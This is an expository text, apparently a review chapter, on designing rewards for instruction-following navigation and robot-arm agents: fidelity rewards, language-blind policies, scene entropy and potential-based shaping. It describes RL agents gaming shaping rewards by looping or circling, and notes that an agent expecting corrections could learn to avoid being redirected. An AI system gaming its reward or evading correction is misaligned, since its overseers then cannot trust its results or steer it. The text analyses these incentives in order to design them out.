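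Ilharco and colleagues used nDTW instead. Each step earned the resulting gain in nDTW, and a successful episode earned a further amount that grew as the agent stopped closer to the goal. Their goal reward was like Jain and colleagues', with an additional −1 for failure. These are the results in unfamiliar R4R buildings:

| Experiment and reward | Success rate | SPL | CLS | nDTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
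| CLS experiment, goal reward | 0.286 | 0.102 | 0.204 | – |
| CLS experiment, fidelity reward | 0.261 | 0.077 | 0.346 | – |
| nDTW experiment, goal reward | 0.287 | 0.150 | 0.334 | 0.269 |
| nDTW experiment, fidelity reward | 0.285 | 0.214 | 0.354 | 0.304 |

In the CLS experiment, the goal-trained agent followed the described routes slightly worse than a random walk, which had a CLS of 0.223. It also made little use of the words about the route. With only the last five words of each instruction, its CLS stayed at 0.204, while the fidelity-trained agent's fell from 0.346 to 0.253. This difference is better evidence for the fidelity reward than the gain in CLS, since an agent trained on CLS would be expected to improve on it.

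The size of the gain is much less certain. The goal-trained agent in the nDTW experiment reached a CLS of 0.334, nearly as high as the fidelity-trained agent in the CLS experiment. So a different implementation and a slightly different goal reward were enough to close most of the gap that Jain and colleagues found. Their two agents also differed in when they were rewarded, since the goal reward arrived at every step and the fidelity reward only at the end. The nDTW experiment is the fairer comparison because both rewards arrived at every step. In that experiment, training for fidelity raised CLS by 0.02 and nDTW by 0.035.

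The success rate fell by 2.5 percentage points in the CLS experiment and by 0.2 in the nDTW experiment, so a fidelity reward doesn't seem to reduce success much. Some of the lost successes may have been episodes in which the agent reached the goal by the wrong route, since the success rate counts those too. Such episodes are especially likely in R4R, because a route can bend back on itself. Landi, Baraldi and colleagues (2019), in *Multimodal Attention Networks for Low-Level Vision-and-Language Navigation*, note that an agent might stop near the goal during the first half of a route and never attempt the second.

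*Success weighted by nDTW* (SDTW) multiplies the two scores, so an agent has to both reach the goal and follow the route to score well. In the nDTW experiment, SDTW was 0.114 with the goal reward and 0.126 with the fidelity reward. Dividing by the success rate gives the average nDTW of successful episodes, which rose from 0.40 to 0.44, so even the agent trained for fidelity often reached the goal by another route.

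A fidelity reward also helped on R2R, even though the described routes are already the shortest. In the CLS experiment, CLS rose from 0.474 to 0.509, a much smaller gain than on R4R. In the nDTW experiment, nDTW rose from 0.544 to 0.583, a slightly larger gain than on R4R. SPL also rose in both experiments, so part of the benefit probably came from the agents wandering less. When Landi and colleagues added the nDTW reward to an agent trained by imitation, nDTW rose from 0.36 to 0.41 while the success rate stayed at 0.40.

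### The cost of a reference path

A fidelity reward needs a reference path for every training instruction. Navigation datasets include these paths because their designers chose each path before anyone described it. A command given to a robot at home has no reference path until a person draws or walks one.

The reward also treats that one path as the only perfect answer. *Room-Across-Room* (Ku, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) shows how strict this is. Its dataset, RxR, has 126,000 instructions in English, Hindi and Telugu, and 44.5% of its paths are not the shortest route to the goal, so it tests route-following without R4R's artificial joins. People who followed the instructions reached the goal 90% to 97% of the time, depending on the language, but their nDTW averaged only 0.78 to 0.82. Some probably took wrong turns and corrected them. Others read the instruction in a different but also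 correct way, and a fidelity reward would have given them a lower score for it.

*ActiveVLN* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues for letting agents find their own routes. A success reward based on how close to the goal the agent stopped produced a 48.1% success rate on R2R. Giving nDTW a quarter of the total reward weight lowered this to 46.3%, and giving it a third or a half lowered it to 44.4%. The comparison did not include a measure of how closely the agents followed the routes. Because every R2R route is the shortest path to its goal, it also couldn't show whether they would follow a detour when told to.

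### What navigation researchers reward now

Most of the navigation rewards from 2026 concern the destination. *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) rewards stopping near the goal and penalizes any length beyond the shortest path. *Nipping the Drift in the Bud* (2026) includes SPL in its reward to encourage shorter paths. *WorldVLN* (2026), on flying agents, is an exception because it rewards both reaching the goal and staying close to an expert's trajectory. nDTW is still used for evaluation, and *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) includes it among the field's metrics.

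Hong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleVLN*, provide the strongest case against fidelity rewards. They trained agents first on demonstrations and then with a reward of 1 for success by any route. On RxR-CE, a version of RxR in which the agent takes small steps instead of jumping between viewpoints, the second stage raised one model's success rate from 65.6% to 79.2% and its nDTW from 0.678 to 0.803, even though the reward did not depend on the route. A likely explanation is that the demonstrations had already taught the agent to follow descriptions, and an agent that gets lost less often also strays less from the reference path.

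That explanation may not carry over to agents without such demonstrations. In *ZeroVLN*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) deliberately train their vision-language model without navigation demonstrations. They reward it for success, for reaching the goal area for the first time, for getting closer and for discovering relevant objects. Even on RxR-CE, they evaluate it by success, SPL and distance from the goal, so an agent that ignored the described route could still get excellent scores.

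Ye, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *ETP-R1*, choose the reward to suit the instructions. For R2R they reward success and SPL. For RxR they use

$$r = \text{nDTW} + \text{SDTW} + \text{gSPL} - \frac{d_{\text{final}}}{6}$$

where $d_{\text{final}}$ is the remaining distance to the goal and gSPL is SPL with the length of the reference path in place of the shortest distance. They made that change because ordinary SPL would reward shortcuts that depart from the instruction. Both robots in the piano example would get a gSPL of 1, so the nDTW terms have to separate them. Training with this reward raised nDTW on RxR-CE from 0.638 to 0.653 and success from 58.3% to 59.9%. Ye and colleagues did not train a goal-rewarded agent on RxR for comparison, so the gain could come from reinforcement learning in general.

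### Deciding whether a command describes a route

Choosing one reward for a whole dataset works when its instructions are all alike, but a household robot will hear some commands that specify only a result and others that also specify a route. A useful test for each command is to imagine two agents that reach exactly the same final state by different routes. If the speaker would accept both, the reward should depend only on the final state. If the speaker would reject one because of something in the command, the reward has to include the route.

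By this rule, "put the red cup on the shelf" describes an end state, so rewarding similarity to a demonstrator's arm movements would be a mistake. It would have penalised the arm that learned to push a can to a pot instead of carrying it. "Carry the cup to the shelf without tilting it" describes a route as well. Directions are harder to classify, because people often mention landmarks only to help the listener find the place. Someone who says "the bathroom is down the hall, second door on the left" would presumably accept a different route.

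Even when the route matters, the reward may not need a full reference path. For the piano command, a program could check that the robot passed within a metre of the sofa, then crossed the left doorway, then stopped at the piano. This accepts every route that fits the command, but someone has to write a test for each landmark. Prohibitions such as "don't go through the bedroom" especially need their own check. On a reference path of ten points, straying 2 m at a single point lowers nDTW only from 1 to about 0.94, even if it takes the robot into the bedroom.

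## Making the reward depend on the words

A reward function can score every command correctly and still not train the agent to use the words. Suppose the training kitchen has one cup and one shelf, and the command is always "put the red cup on the shelf". A policy that reads the command and a policy that shelves whatever cup it sees both get full reward, so training does not favour the one that reads. A policy that acts on what it sees and ignores the command is *language-blind*.

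### How much a blind policy can earn

Most training sets mix scenes that need the instruction with scenes that don't. Say that 80% of scenes allow one sensible task, and 20% allow four tasks that are equally likely to be the one commanded. A blind policy does best by always choosing the most common task in each scene, which gives it a success rate of

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 0.85$$

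Someone who saw only the 85% would probably conclude that the agent follows commands well. Learning to read the commands can add at most 15 points, and it adds less early in training. For example, if the robot still drops 40% of the cups, a blind policy earns 0.51. Learning to read would raise this to 0.60, while learning to stop dropping the cups would raise it to 0.85.

Penalizing wrong picks barely helps, so the scenes have to change. If a wrong pick subtracts 1 point, guessing among four objects lowers the reward on average, but the blind policy can avoid that loss by not moving in those scenes and still collect 0.80.

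### Scene entropy

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, propose a way to measure how much a training set requires its instructions. *Scene entropy* is the uncertainty about the task, in bits, that remains when the starting scene is known:

$$H_{\text{scene}} = \sum_s w_s \sum_t q_{s,t} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{s,t}}$$

Here $w_s$ is the share of training demonstrations that start from scene *s*, and $q_{s,t}$ is the share of those that carry out task *t*. Paraphrases of a command count as one task, and small random shifts of the objects don't create a new scene. If every task has the same number of demonstrations, a scene with $K_s$ of the *K* tasks contributes $(K_s/K)\log_2 K_s$. RoboFollow, a simulated benchmark, has 75 training tasks in six groups of 16, 16, 16, 16, 7 and 4, so

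$$H_{\text{scene}} = \tfrac{64}{75}\log_2 16 + \tfrac{7}{75}\log_2 7 + \tfrac{4}{75}\log_2 4 = 3.78 \text{ bits}$$

The 80/20 example has only 0.4 bits. In RoboFollow, a policy that can't see the command could complete at most one task in each of the six groups, or 6 of the 75 tasks, so its success rate can't exceed 8%.

The four standard LIBERO suites average 0.88 bits, but nearly all of that comes from LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene. Every task in the Spatial and Object suites has its own arrangement of objects, and only two of the ten tasks in the Long suite share a scene. The blind ceilings in the table follow from these numbers, and two groups have measured how close real models come to them. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA with the instruction hidden throughout. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the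 instruction only at test time, using two models trained with instructions, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5.

| LIBERO suite | Scene entropy (bits) | Blind ceiling | Trained without instructions | OpenVLA-OFT, instruction removed | π0.5, instruction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0 | 100% | 90.2% | 83.2% | 68.2% |
| Object | 0 | 100% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 56.6% |
| Goal | 3.32 | 10% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 10.2% |
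| Long | 0.20 | 90% | 86.0% | 85.0% | 71.6% |

The model given no instructions averaged 71%, close to the average ceiling of 75%. With instructions, the same architecture averaged 96.5%, and most of the difference came from the Goal suite. So a high LIBERO average shows that a model uses language somewhere, but it is weak evidence that the model uses language in the other three suites.

### Swapping the command

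A policy that succeeds without an instruction might still obey one that conflicts with the scene's usual task. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, tested this by keeping the starting scene fixed and giving the policy an instruction for a different task that was possible there. On the Goal suite, OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 97% of episodes. On the Object suite, it did so in only 0% to 1%, and in nearly all the other episodes it completed the scene's usual task. A single policy trained on all four suites gave almost the same results, so one network can follow instructions in one scene and ignore them in another.

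π0.5 behaved differently on Object. It completed the instructed task in 28% of episodes, the usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%. How much influence a redundant instruction keeps therefore seems to depend on how the model was trained.

Xie and Alanwar also tried to cause blindness. They painted a coloured square on the Goal training images, with a different colour for each task, so that the image always identified the task and the instruction was redundant. The resulting policy still obeyed 92% of swapped instructions, against 93% for a policy trained without squares, so redundancy alone did not make it ignore the instruction. They attribute this to the pretrained language pathway, which already fitted the data and left little to learn from the squares. Redundant instructions make blindness possible, but it also depends on which cue the network learns to use first.

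In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced a command to put salad dressing in a basket with "xxx", and the policy fetched the dressing anyway. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed on the empty spot where it usually stood. Models that scored over 90% on LIBERO nearly always failed after changes to the task or to the objects' positions. However, as Xie and Alanwar point out, the salad dressing examples come from the Object suite, where the layout already identifies the task. The failures after objects moved are evidence that the models memorised positions, which is a separate problem from ignoring words.

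Some failures on swapped commands also come from a lack of skill. Fang and colleagues gave models new but feasible commands in familiar LIBERO scenes. π0.5 completed the new task 13.2% of the time and the old one 60.9%. In one set of scenes, removing the object used in the old task raised the average success of three models from 20% to 40%. The models had clearly been reaching for the familiar object, but they still failed most of the time without it. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found that the new command can be decoded from a policy's internal activations even while the arm heads for the old target, so at least some of these policies encode the command without acting on it.

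### When a policy needs the sentence but doesn't understand it

RoboFollow's scenes are ambiguous enough that a policy can't do well without the instruction. Its tasks cover spatial relations, object properties, constraints on movement, and simple logic such as "if A then B, else C". Guo and colleagues trained nine policies on 50 demonstrations of each task. Seven were VLAs and two were world action models, which also predict how the scene will change.

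The test has four levels. At L0, the scene and command are familiar. At L1, the command stays the same but the objects' positions change. For "pick up the block to the right of the red ball", the red and green balls might be swapped, so the command now refers to a different block. L2 keeps the familiar scene but recombines familiar words in the command, so the original block might be described as "the block to the left of the red cylinder". L3 changes both the layout and the command. The movements needed at every level appear in the training data.

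Guo and colleagues score intent separately from execution. The intent score measures whether the robot goes for the right object, place or logical branch, even if it fumbles. The execution score measures whether it physically completes each stage. π0.5 had the highest average intent score of the nine policies:

| π0.5 intent score (%) | L0: familiar | L1: objects swapped | L2: words recombined | L3: both |
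|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 99.1 | 45.5 | 58.0 | 44.9 |
| Object properties | 100.0 | 77.5 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
| Movement constraints | 85.0 | 66.9 | 30.0 | 42.5 |
| Logic | 84.1 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 22.9 |
| Average with an empty instruction | 14.9 | 8.0 | 14.3 | 12.0 |

Six of the nine policies had an intent score of exactly 0 on spatial relations after objects swapped positions. One of them, π0, had scored 98.2% in the familiar layout.

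π0.5 did need the instructions. When they were left empty, it completed 6.3% of tasks in the familiar spatial scene, which is the rate a robot would get by always doing the same one of the sixteen tasks. Guo and colleagues conclude that the policies treat instructions as shallow task identifiers. A policy can learn which movement goes with a particular sentence without learning what "right of" means.

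The training data allowed this because the objects in the spatial family always had the same layout, apart from shifts of 1 to 2 cm, so "the block to the right of the red ball" was always in the same place. A reward computed on those scenes would have had the same weakness, since reaching for the memorised place would have earned full reward. Scene entropy can't detect the problem because it measures whether the task can be inferred from the scene, and here the position can be inferred from the sentence alone.

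On object properties, going from 25 to 50 demonstrations of the same kind per task raised π0.5's intent score by only 4 to 6 points at each changed level. Using five wordings of each command instead of one raised the L3 score from 41.5% to 53.0% but left L2 almost unchanged. Training on more varied layouts seems the most promising fix, but Guo and colleagues did not try it.

### Attempts to strengthen the instruction

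Lian and colleagues explain blindness with information theory. With *c* for the instruction, *a* for the action and *o* for the image,

$$I(c; a \mid o) \le H(c \mid o)$$

The left side measures how much the action reveals about the instruction to someone who already has the image. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction is given the image. If the image always determines the instruction, both sides are zero, and the network can learn to imitate the actions without connecting them to the words.

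Their method, LangForce, adds a training objective based on a log-likelihood ratio:

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid o, c)}{p(a \mid o)} = \log p(c \mid a, o) - \log p(c \mid o)$$

The ratio is high when an action is much more likely with the instruction than without it. Suppose a red and a blue cup are on the table and each is equally likely to be named. Reaching for the red cup raises the probability of "pick up the red cup" from a half to 1, so the log ratio is one bit. If the scene always came with that command, the probability would already be 1 and no action could score above zero. LangForce therefore needs some ambiguous scenes, and Lian and colleagues recommend collecting more of them. They train the network with and without access to the instruction and add an approximation of the ratio to the loss.

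LangForce improved success from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv, a set of simulated tasks that look different from the training data, and from 47.8% to 52.6% on the kitchen benchmark RoboCasa. The best evidence that it helps with language comes from a test on a real arm that had learned to pick up four kinds of vegetable in the same scene. The arm's success rate rose from 59% to 81% over 120 trials. Better grasping could account for some of that gain, since success was measured by completed tasks.

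Guo and colleagues tested LangForce and three other remedies on RoboFollow's object-property tasks, training only on that family. These are the intent scores:

| Policy | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 93.6 | 75.7 | 37.8 | 45.8 |
| π0.5 with classifier-free guidance (1.2) | 55.9 | 50.4 | 31.2 | 31.2 |
| Qwen-GR00T, with a stronger VLM | 67.9 | 6.3 | 31.1 | 14.8 |
| Qwen-GR00T, also trained on questions about the scene | 68.2 | 0.0 | 21.8 | 0.0 |
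| LangForce | 65.1 | 6.3 | 18.6 | 0.0 |

LangForce did no better than Qwen-GR00T at any level. This doesn't contradict the earlier gains, because RoboFollow's training scenes already forced the policy to use the sentence. LangForce strengthens the link between sentence and action, so it had less to add here, and it doesn't teach the policy how the words combine.

Recognising the red cube is evidently not enough to make the arm go to it. The stronger VLM answered 19 of 20 questions about the scene correctly and the one inside the fine-tuned π0.5 answered only 3, but the policy built on the stronger VLM performed worse. Guo and colleagues also trained on visual questions alongside robot data, which should stop the VLM from forgetting language, but this didn't help. None of their three question sets raised the L1 score above 3.5%.

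*Classifier-free guidance* computes one action with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{blind}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{full}} - a_{\text{blind}}), \qquad \omega > 1$$

Fang and colleagues used a version of this to raise π0.5's success on new commands from 13.2% to 16.8%, or to 21.7% with a separately trained blind policy. On RoboFollow, guidance lowered the scores at every level. Guo and colleagues argue that moving away from the blind action makes sense when a scene has one usual task, because the blind action is then a stable habit. With sixteen possible tasks, the blind action is a guess, so moving away from it adds noise.

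### What reinforcement learning adds

Most of this evidence comes from policies trained by imitation, so it doesn't directly show what happens when a reward penalises the wrong choice. The 85% ceiling applies to both imitation and reinforcement learning, but a reinforcement learning agent also learns from trying actions that no demonstrator showed.

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with imitation learning on a simulated pick-and-place task. The reward was 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object and 1.0 for placing it. The imitation policy learned from 16,000 demonstrations, beyond which more did not help. Both policies did about equally well in the training setting, but the reinforcement learning policy did 42.6% better with unseen objects and tables.

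The gains were large for execution, such as starting from a new arm position or coping when an object moved partway through the task. They were moderate for semantics, which covered unseen objects, new phrasings and scenes with two candidate objects. Changes in visual appearance affected both policies about equally. Liu and colleagues suggest that trial and error taught a grasp that depends less on the type of object. That would explain much of the semantic gain even if the policy understood commands no better. The scenes with two candidates were new tasks in the test, so the training scenes may rarely have included a wrong object to choose.

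Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, trained directly on new commands in familiar LIBERO scenes. A policy mostly fails at such commands, and GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn 0. Their method uses a VLM to describe what a failed attempt did accomplish, then also trains on the attempt with that description as the command. An episode that puts tape in a bowl earns 0 under "put the green container in the bowl" and 1 under "put the tape in the bowl". A policy that ignores the words can't account for this difference in reward. The method matched GRPO's final performance with about a fifth of the attempts. On a real arm, it raised success from 0% to 56%, compared with 22% for GRPO. Some of the improvement may come from extra practice at handling objects.

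A command can also change partway through an episode. In *Heed*, Yardımcı (2026) switched the instruction during LIBERO-Goal tasks, where policies have to read it at the start. The VLA GR00T N1.7 completed the new task in 96 of 2,160 episodes, and π0.5 in 18. Once the arm is moving towards the bowl, a policy can infer the task from the image, so imitation training gives it little incentive to keep reading the instruction. Yardımcı proposes switching instructions during training and giving an "obedience reward" only for fulfilling the current one, but has not yet published results from training with this reward.

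### Wrong reward or wrong training scenes

An agent may ignore the words of a command because of a misspecified reward or goal misgeneralisation. If the reward function gives reward for any cup on the shelf, adding more cups to the kitchen won't teach the robot to use the command's wording. If the function checks for the named cup but every training scene had only one cup, rewriting the reward won't help. Running the reward function on a failed episode shows which problem is the cause, as it did for the left-hand cup. A learned reward model can also confuse the two cups, so it needs separate tests.

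*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces misgeneralisation to features that predict reward in training but not afterwards. One remedy is to choose training scenes by *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward and what the policy earned. In the 80/20 example, the blind policy's average regret is 0.15 overall but 0.75 in the ambiguous scenes, so a method that selects scenes with high regret would train on the ambiguous ones much more often. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that approximately maximising average reward can lead to goal misgeneralisation, while minimising the worst expected regret cannot. In its grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than random variation, though they did not always find a policy that minimises the worst expected regret.

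### Building and testing the scenes

The designer should start by putting several possible tasks in each scene and drawing the command independently of the layout. For example, three cups and two destinations, a shelf and a tray, give six possible commands per scene. If all six are equally likely, the entropy of the command given the scene is 2.58 bits, and a policy that ignores the command can succeed only about 17% of the time.

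The distractors have to be targets in other episodes. If no command names the green cup, the policy can learn to avoid green without using the command. The cups should also change places between episodes, so that "the red cup" doesn't always mean the same coordinates. A few combinations, such as the blue cup and the tray, should be kept out of training to test whether the policy can combine words from its training in new ways.

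Before relying on the success rate, the designer should run the trained policy with an empty instruction. In this kitchen, the policy should then succeed at most about 17% of the time. A 60% success rate would mean that the policy can infer the command from something else, perhaps because the simulator always puts the named cup nearest the gripper.

The next test is to keep the scene fixed and swap the command, recording whether the robot does the new task, the old task or neither. Doing the old task suggests that it is ignoring the words, while doing neither may mean that it can't perform the new task. Paraphrases need a separate test because they shouldn't change the behaviour. Swapping the command after the arm has started moving is also useful, since a policy that responds to the command at the start may stop responding to it later.

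A drop in success on the original task does not by itself show that a robot obeyed a new instruction. *DeRail* (2026) replaced LIBERO instructions with "remain still", and success on the original Goal tasks fell to between 1.6% and 12.8%. But in recordings from the Object suite, the arms often kept moving and carried out a different task.

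## Adding intermediate rewards

With a sparse reward, an agent that has never succeeded has nothing to learn from, because every attempt earns 0. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DoorKey-8×8, a grid world where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. Agents rewarded only at the goal succeeded 2.3% of the time after 3,000 episodes, while those that also received small hand-written bonuses along the way succeeded every time.

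Bonuses of this kind are called *shaping rewards*. Their main risk is that the agent collects them instead of finishing the task, as the arm did when it flipped the Lego brick. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes how Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, in 1998, rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 m, earning reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

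### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state a number Φ, its *potential*, which is higher in states closer to success. For an agent that follows commands, the potential also depends on the instruction. The shaping reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* is

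$$F(s, s', c) = \gamma\,\Phi(s', c) - \Phi(s, c)$$

Over an episode that runs from $s_0$ to $s_T$, these rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}, c) - \Phi(s_t, c)\right] = \gamma^{T}\,\Phi(s_T, c) - \Phi(s_0, c)$$

Every potential between the first and the last cancels, because one step adds it and the next subtracts it with the same discount. If the designer sets the final potential to 0, only $-\Phi(s_0, c)$ remains. The agent controls neither the starting state nor the command, so shaping changes every policy's total reward by the same amount. The best policy therefore stays the best, and nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

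The final potential has to be 0 however the episode ends, including when time runs out. Suppose Φ is 0.8 whenever the red cup is at shelf height and 0 otherwise, shelving the cup earns 1, and there is no discounting. When the robot lets go of the cup, the cup ends up on the shelf 40% of the time and on the floor otherwise. Without the final zero, holding the cup at shelf height until time runs out earns 0.8, while letting go earns 0.4 × (1 + 0.8) = 0.72, so the best policy is never to let go. With the final zero, holding the cup earns 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 and letting go earns 0.4.

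The instruction also has to stay the same throughout the episode. If a person changes the command from *c* to *c′* at step *k*, and the program computes all later shaping rewards with *c′*, the total gains an extra term:

$$\gamma^{k}\left[\Phi(s_k, c) - \Phi(s_k, c')\right]$$

This term is largest when the agent is close to the old target and far from the new one, so an agent that expects corrections could earn more by avoiding places where it might be sent next. The designer can remove the extra term by treating the command as part of the state. The step on which the command changes then earns $\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}, c') - \Phi(s_k, c)$, and the sum cancels as before.

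The ideal potential is the highest total reward that the agent can still earn from each state. Computing it exactly would mean solving the task, so designers estimate it. Ng and colleagues tried this in a grid world where each step cost 1 point and a move went in the intended direction about 80% of the time. They used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In another grid, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach the goal. There the potential was

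$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

where *n* is the number of flags already collected and *t* is an estimate of the steps the whole task takes. If *t* is 40, the potential rises from −36 at the start to −12 after three flags. The same design would suit a command with several ordered parts, such as "open the door, then pick up the key".

The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not how quickly training finds it. If the command were to shelve the red cup but the potential rose as the robot approached the blue one, the best policy would stay the same, but early exploration would be steered toward the wrong cup.

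### Progress rewards and loops

Jain and colleagues' goal reward paid for the distance gained at each step. A simpler progress reward gives +1 for any step that brings the agent closer and −1 for any step that takes it farther away. The two rewards look similar but treat loops differently. Suppose an agent moves between fixed viewpoints that are unevenly spaced. It takes two short steps towards the goal and then one long step back:

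| Step | Distance to goal | Reward for distance gained | Reward of +1 or −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m to 9 m | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 9 m to 8 m | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | 8 m to 10 m | −2 | −1 |
| Whole loop | back at 10 m | 0 | +1 |

Distance gained is a potential-based reward in which Φ is minus the distance and γ is 1. If training discounts later rewards by 0.99 per step, an agent rewarded with the plain difference in distance still gains 0.03 per loop. Only the full formula, with γ equal to the training discount and a final potential of 0, makes the total independent of the path. The +1 or −1 reward is not potential-based, because it ignores how much each step changes the distance. It is safe on a grid where every move changes the distance by exactly one cell, since any loop there has as many steps away as towards.

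*VLN BERT* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used the +1 or −1 reward to train a navigation agent on Room-to-Room. The agent also received +2 for stopping within 3 m of the target and −2 for stopping anywhere else. (The printed formula gives +1 for moving away, but the accompanying text makes clear that this is a slip.) An agent that starts 10 m away, takes eight 1 m steps towards the target and stops earns 8 + 2 = 10. An agent that first goes round the loop five times earns 15. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the looping agent still earns more, 13.0 against 9.6.

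Hong and colleagues warn that an agent could learn a longer or cyclic path to collect more reward. They added the gain in nDTW at each step, a reward of twice the final nDTW for a successful episode, and a penalty for leaving the target after coming within 1 m of it. These additions reduce the incentive to take such paths but don't remove it. The nDTW terms can differ by at most 3 between two paths, so if the episode were long enough, four loops would earn more than the agent lost in nDTW reward.

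The additions had little effect in practice. They shortened the average path in unfamiliar buildings from 12.6 m to 11.9 m for one version of the agent and from 12.9 m to 12.0 m for another, while success rose by about half a percentage point in each. The agents had evidently not been looping much before, probably because Hong and colleagues also trained them to imitate the reference paths. An agent trained by reward alone would not have those paths to imitate, so rewarding the distance gained seems the better choice.

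### Shaping from the instruction itself

A distance reward requires the designer to know where the goal is. *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2019) proposed LEARN, which instead estimates whether the agent's actions so far match the instruction. LEARN was tested on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a character climbs ladders, jumps over skulls and collects keys.

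They cut recordings of people playing the game into 2,708 three-second clips and paid workers to describe them, which gave 6,870 usable descriptions. They then trained a network to predict whether a description matched a set of actions. Besides the description, the network received only the fraction of time spent on each action, not the screen images or the order of the actions. For "jump over the skull while going to the left", it should give a high score to an agent that often jumps and moves left.

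During reinforcement learning, LEARN's potential is the probability that the instruction and the agent's actions so far are related, minus the probability that they are unrelated. This potential depends on the agent's past actions rather than the current state of the game, so Goyal and colleagues extended the proof by adding the action counts to the state. Their proof does not cover the end of an episode, when the potential still has to be 0.

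The experiments covered 15 tasks, each with a fixed start and goal and three human-written descriptions. After 500,000 training steps, agents with the language reward had successfully completed an average of 1,529 episodes, against 903 for agents with only the sparse reward. The agents with the language reward needed about 30% fewer steps to reach 903. Learning was significantly faster on 11 tasks, slower on one and no different on three. The slower task included descriptions with the word "jump". Goyal and colleagues suggest that players usually jump while moving left or right, and that people use "jump" for all of these actions, which makes it hard to link the word to one button.

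LEARN's results are good evidence that descriptions can help an agent learn a single task faster. They are weaker evidence about whether an agent can follow new commands, because each training run had one task in one fixed room. An agent could also earn shaping reward by jumping and moving left when it was nowhere near a skull.

### Rewarding simpler commands inside a longer one

*ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) rewards an agent for completing simpler commands on the way to a more complex one. An agent told to "put the red ball next to the green key" probably has to go to the red ball first, so ELLA gives it a bonus for completing "go to the red ball". The simpler commands don't have to cover the whole task. In this example, the agent still has to discover how to pick up the ball and put it down.

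ELLA uses two classifiers. The first detects whether the current state completes a simple command, and is trained before the agent on 15,000 positive and negative examples for each type of simple command. The second learns during the agent's training which simple commands are relevant to the full instruction. Whenever the agent completes an instruction, ELLA lists the simple commands it completed along the way and keeps only those it also completed in earlier successes with that instruction. For example, if the instruction requires visiting a red ball, every successful run includes that visit, so ELLA keeps it and drops a visit to a blue box that happened by chance in only one run.

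The method includes several protections against reward hacking. Each simple command can earn its bonus λ only once per episode. When the agent succeeds, ELLA subtracts all the bonuses from the final reward, adjusted for discounting. A bonus of 0.25 at step 10 costs 0.31 if the agent succeeds at step 30 with γ = 0.99, so the episode's discounted total is the same as without shaping. Failed episodes keep their bonuses, since otherwise the agent would get no encouragement before its first success. To stop a failure from earning more than the best success, Mirchandani and colleagues require

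$$\lambda < \frac{\gamma^{H} r_H}{|G_\ell|}$$

where *H* is the step limit, $r_H$ is the reward for succeeding on the last permitted step, and $|G_\ell|$ is the number of simple commands. In a single-room task with a limit of 128 steps and 36 simple commands, this gives a bonus of only 0.015, which had little effect on learning. Assuming that a good agent needs at most 40 steps raised the limit to about 0.25, which helped. Bonuses of 3 or more distracted the agent and made training unstable.

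Mirchandani and colleagues compared ELLA in BabyAI with LEARN and with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without shaping. ELLA learned faster on four of six tasks, including one where the agent had to pick up a key of the right colour before opening a door. It made no difference on a task that consisted mostly of going to the object. On a task with more than 1.5 million possible instructions, the gain was marginal, because the agent rarely saw the same instruction twice and so couldn't work out which simple commands were relevant. Each result comes from only three training runs, but the results are better evidence about following instructions than LEARN's, because BabyAI places objects randomly and LEARN was tested in fixed rooms.

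### The case against language shaping

Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023) argue in *A Reminder of its Brittleness* that language shaping looked effective because researchers had compared it with weak agents. They returned to Montezuma's Revenge and added an exploration bonus called random network distillation (RND), which rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. They also simulated language rewards with known faults by comparing the agent's path with target paths for each sentence. The learning score in the table counts successes throughout training, so it is higher for agents that learn faster.

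| Training reward, in addition to the game's own | Learning score | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| Perfect language reward | 0.287 | 100% |
| RND | 0.550 | 100% |
| RND and perfect language reward | 0.608 | 100% |
| RND and language reward with half credit for partial matches | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| RND and language reward with partial matches in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |
| RND and a learned language reward | 0.069 | 16.7% |

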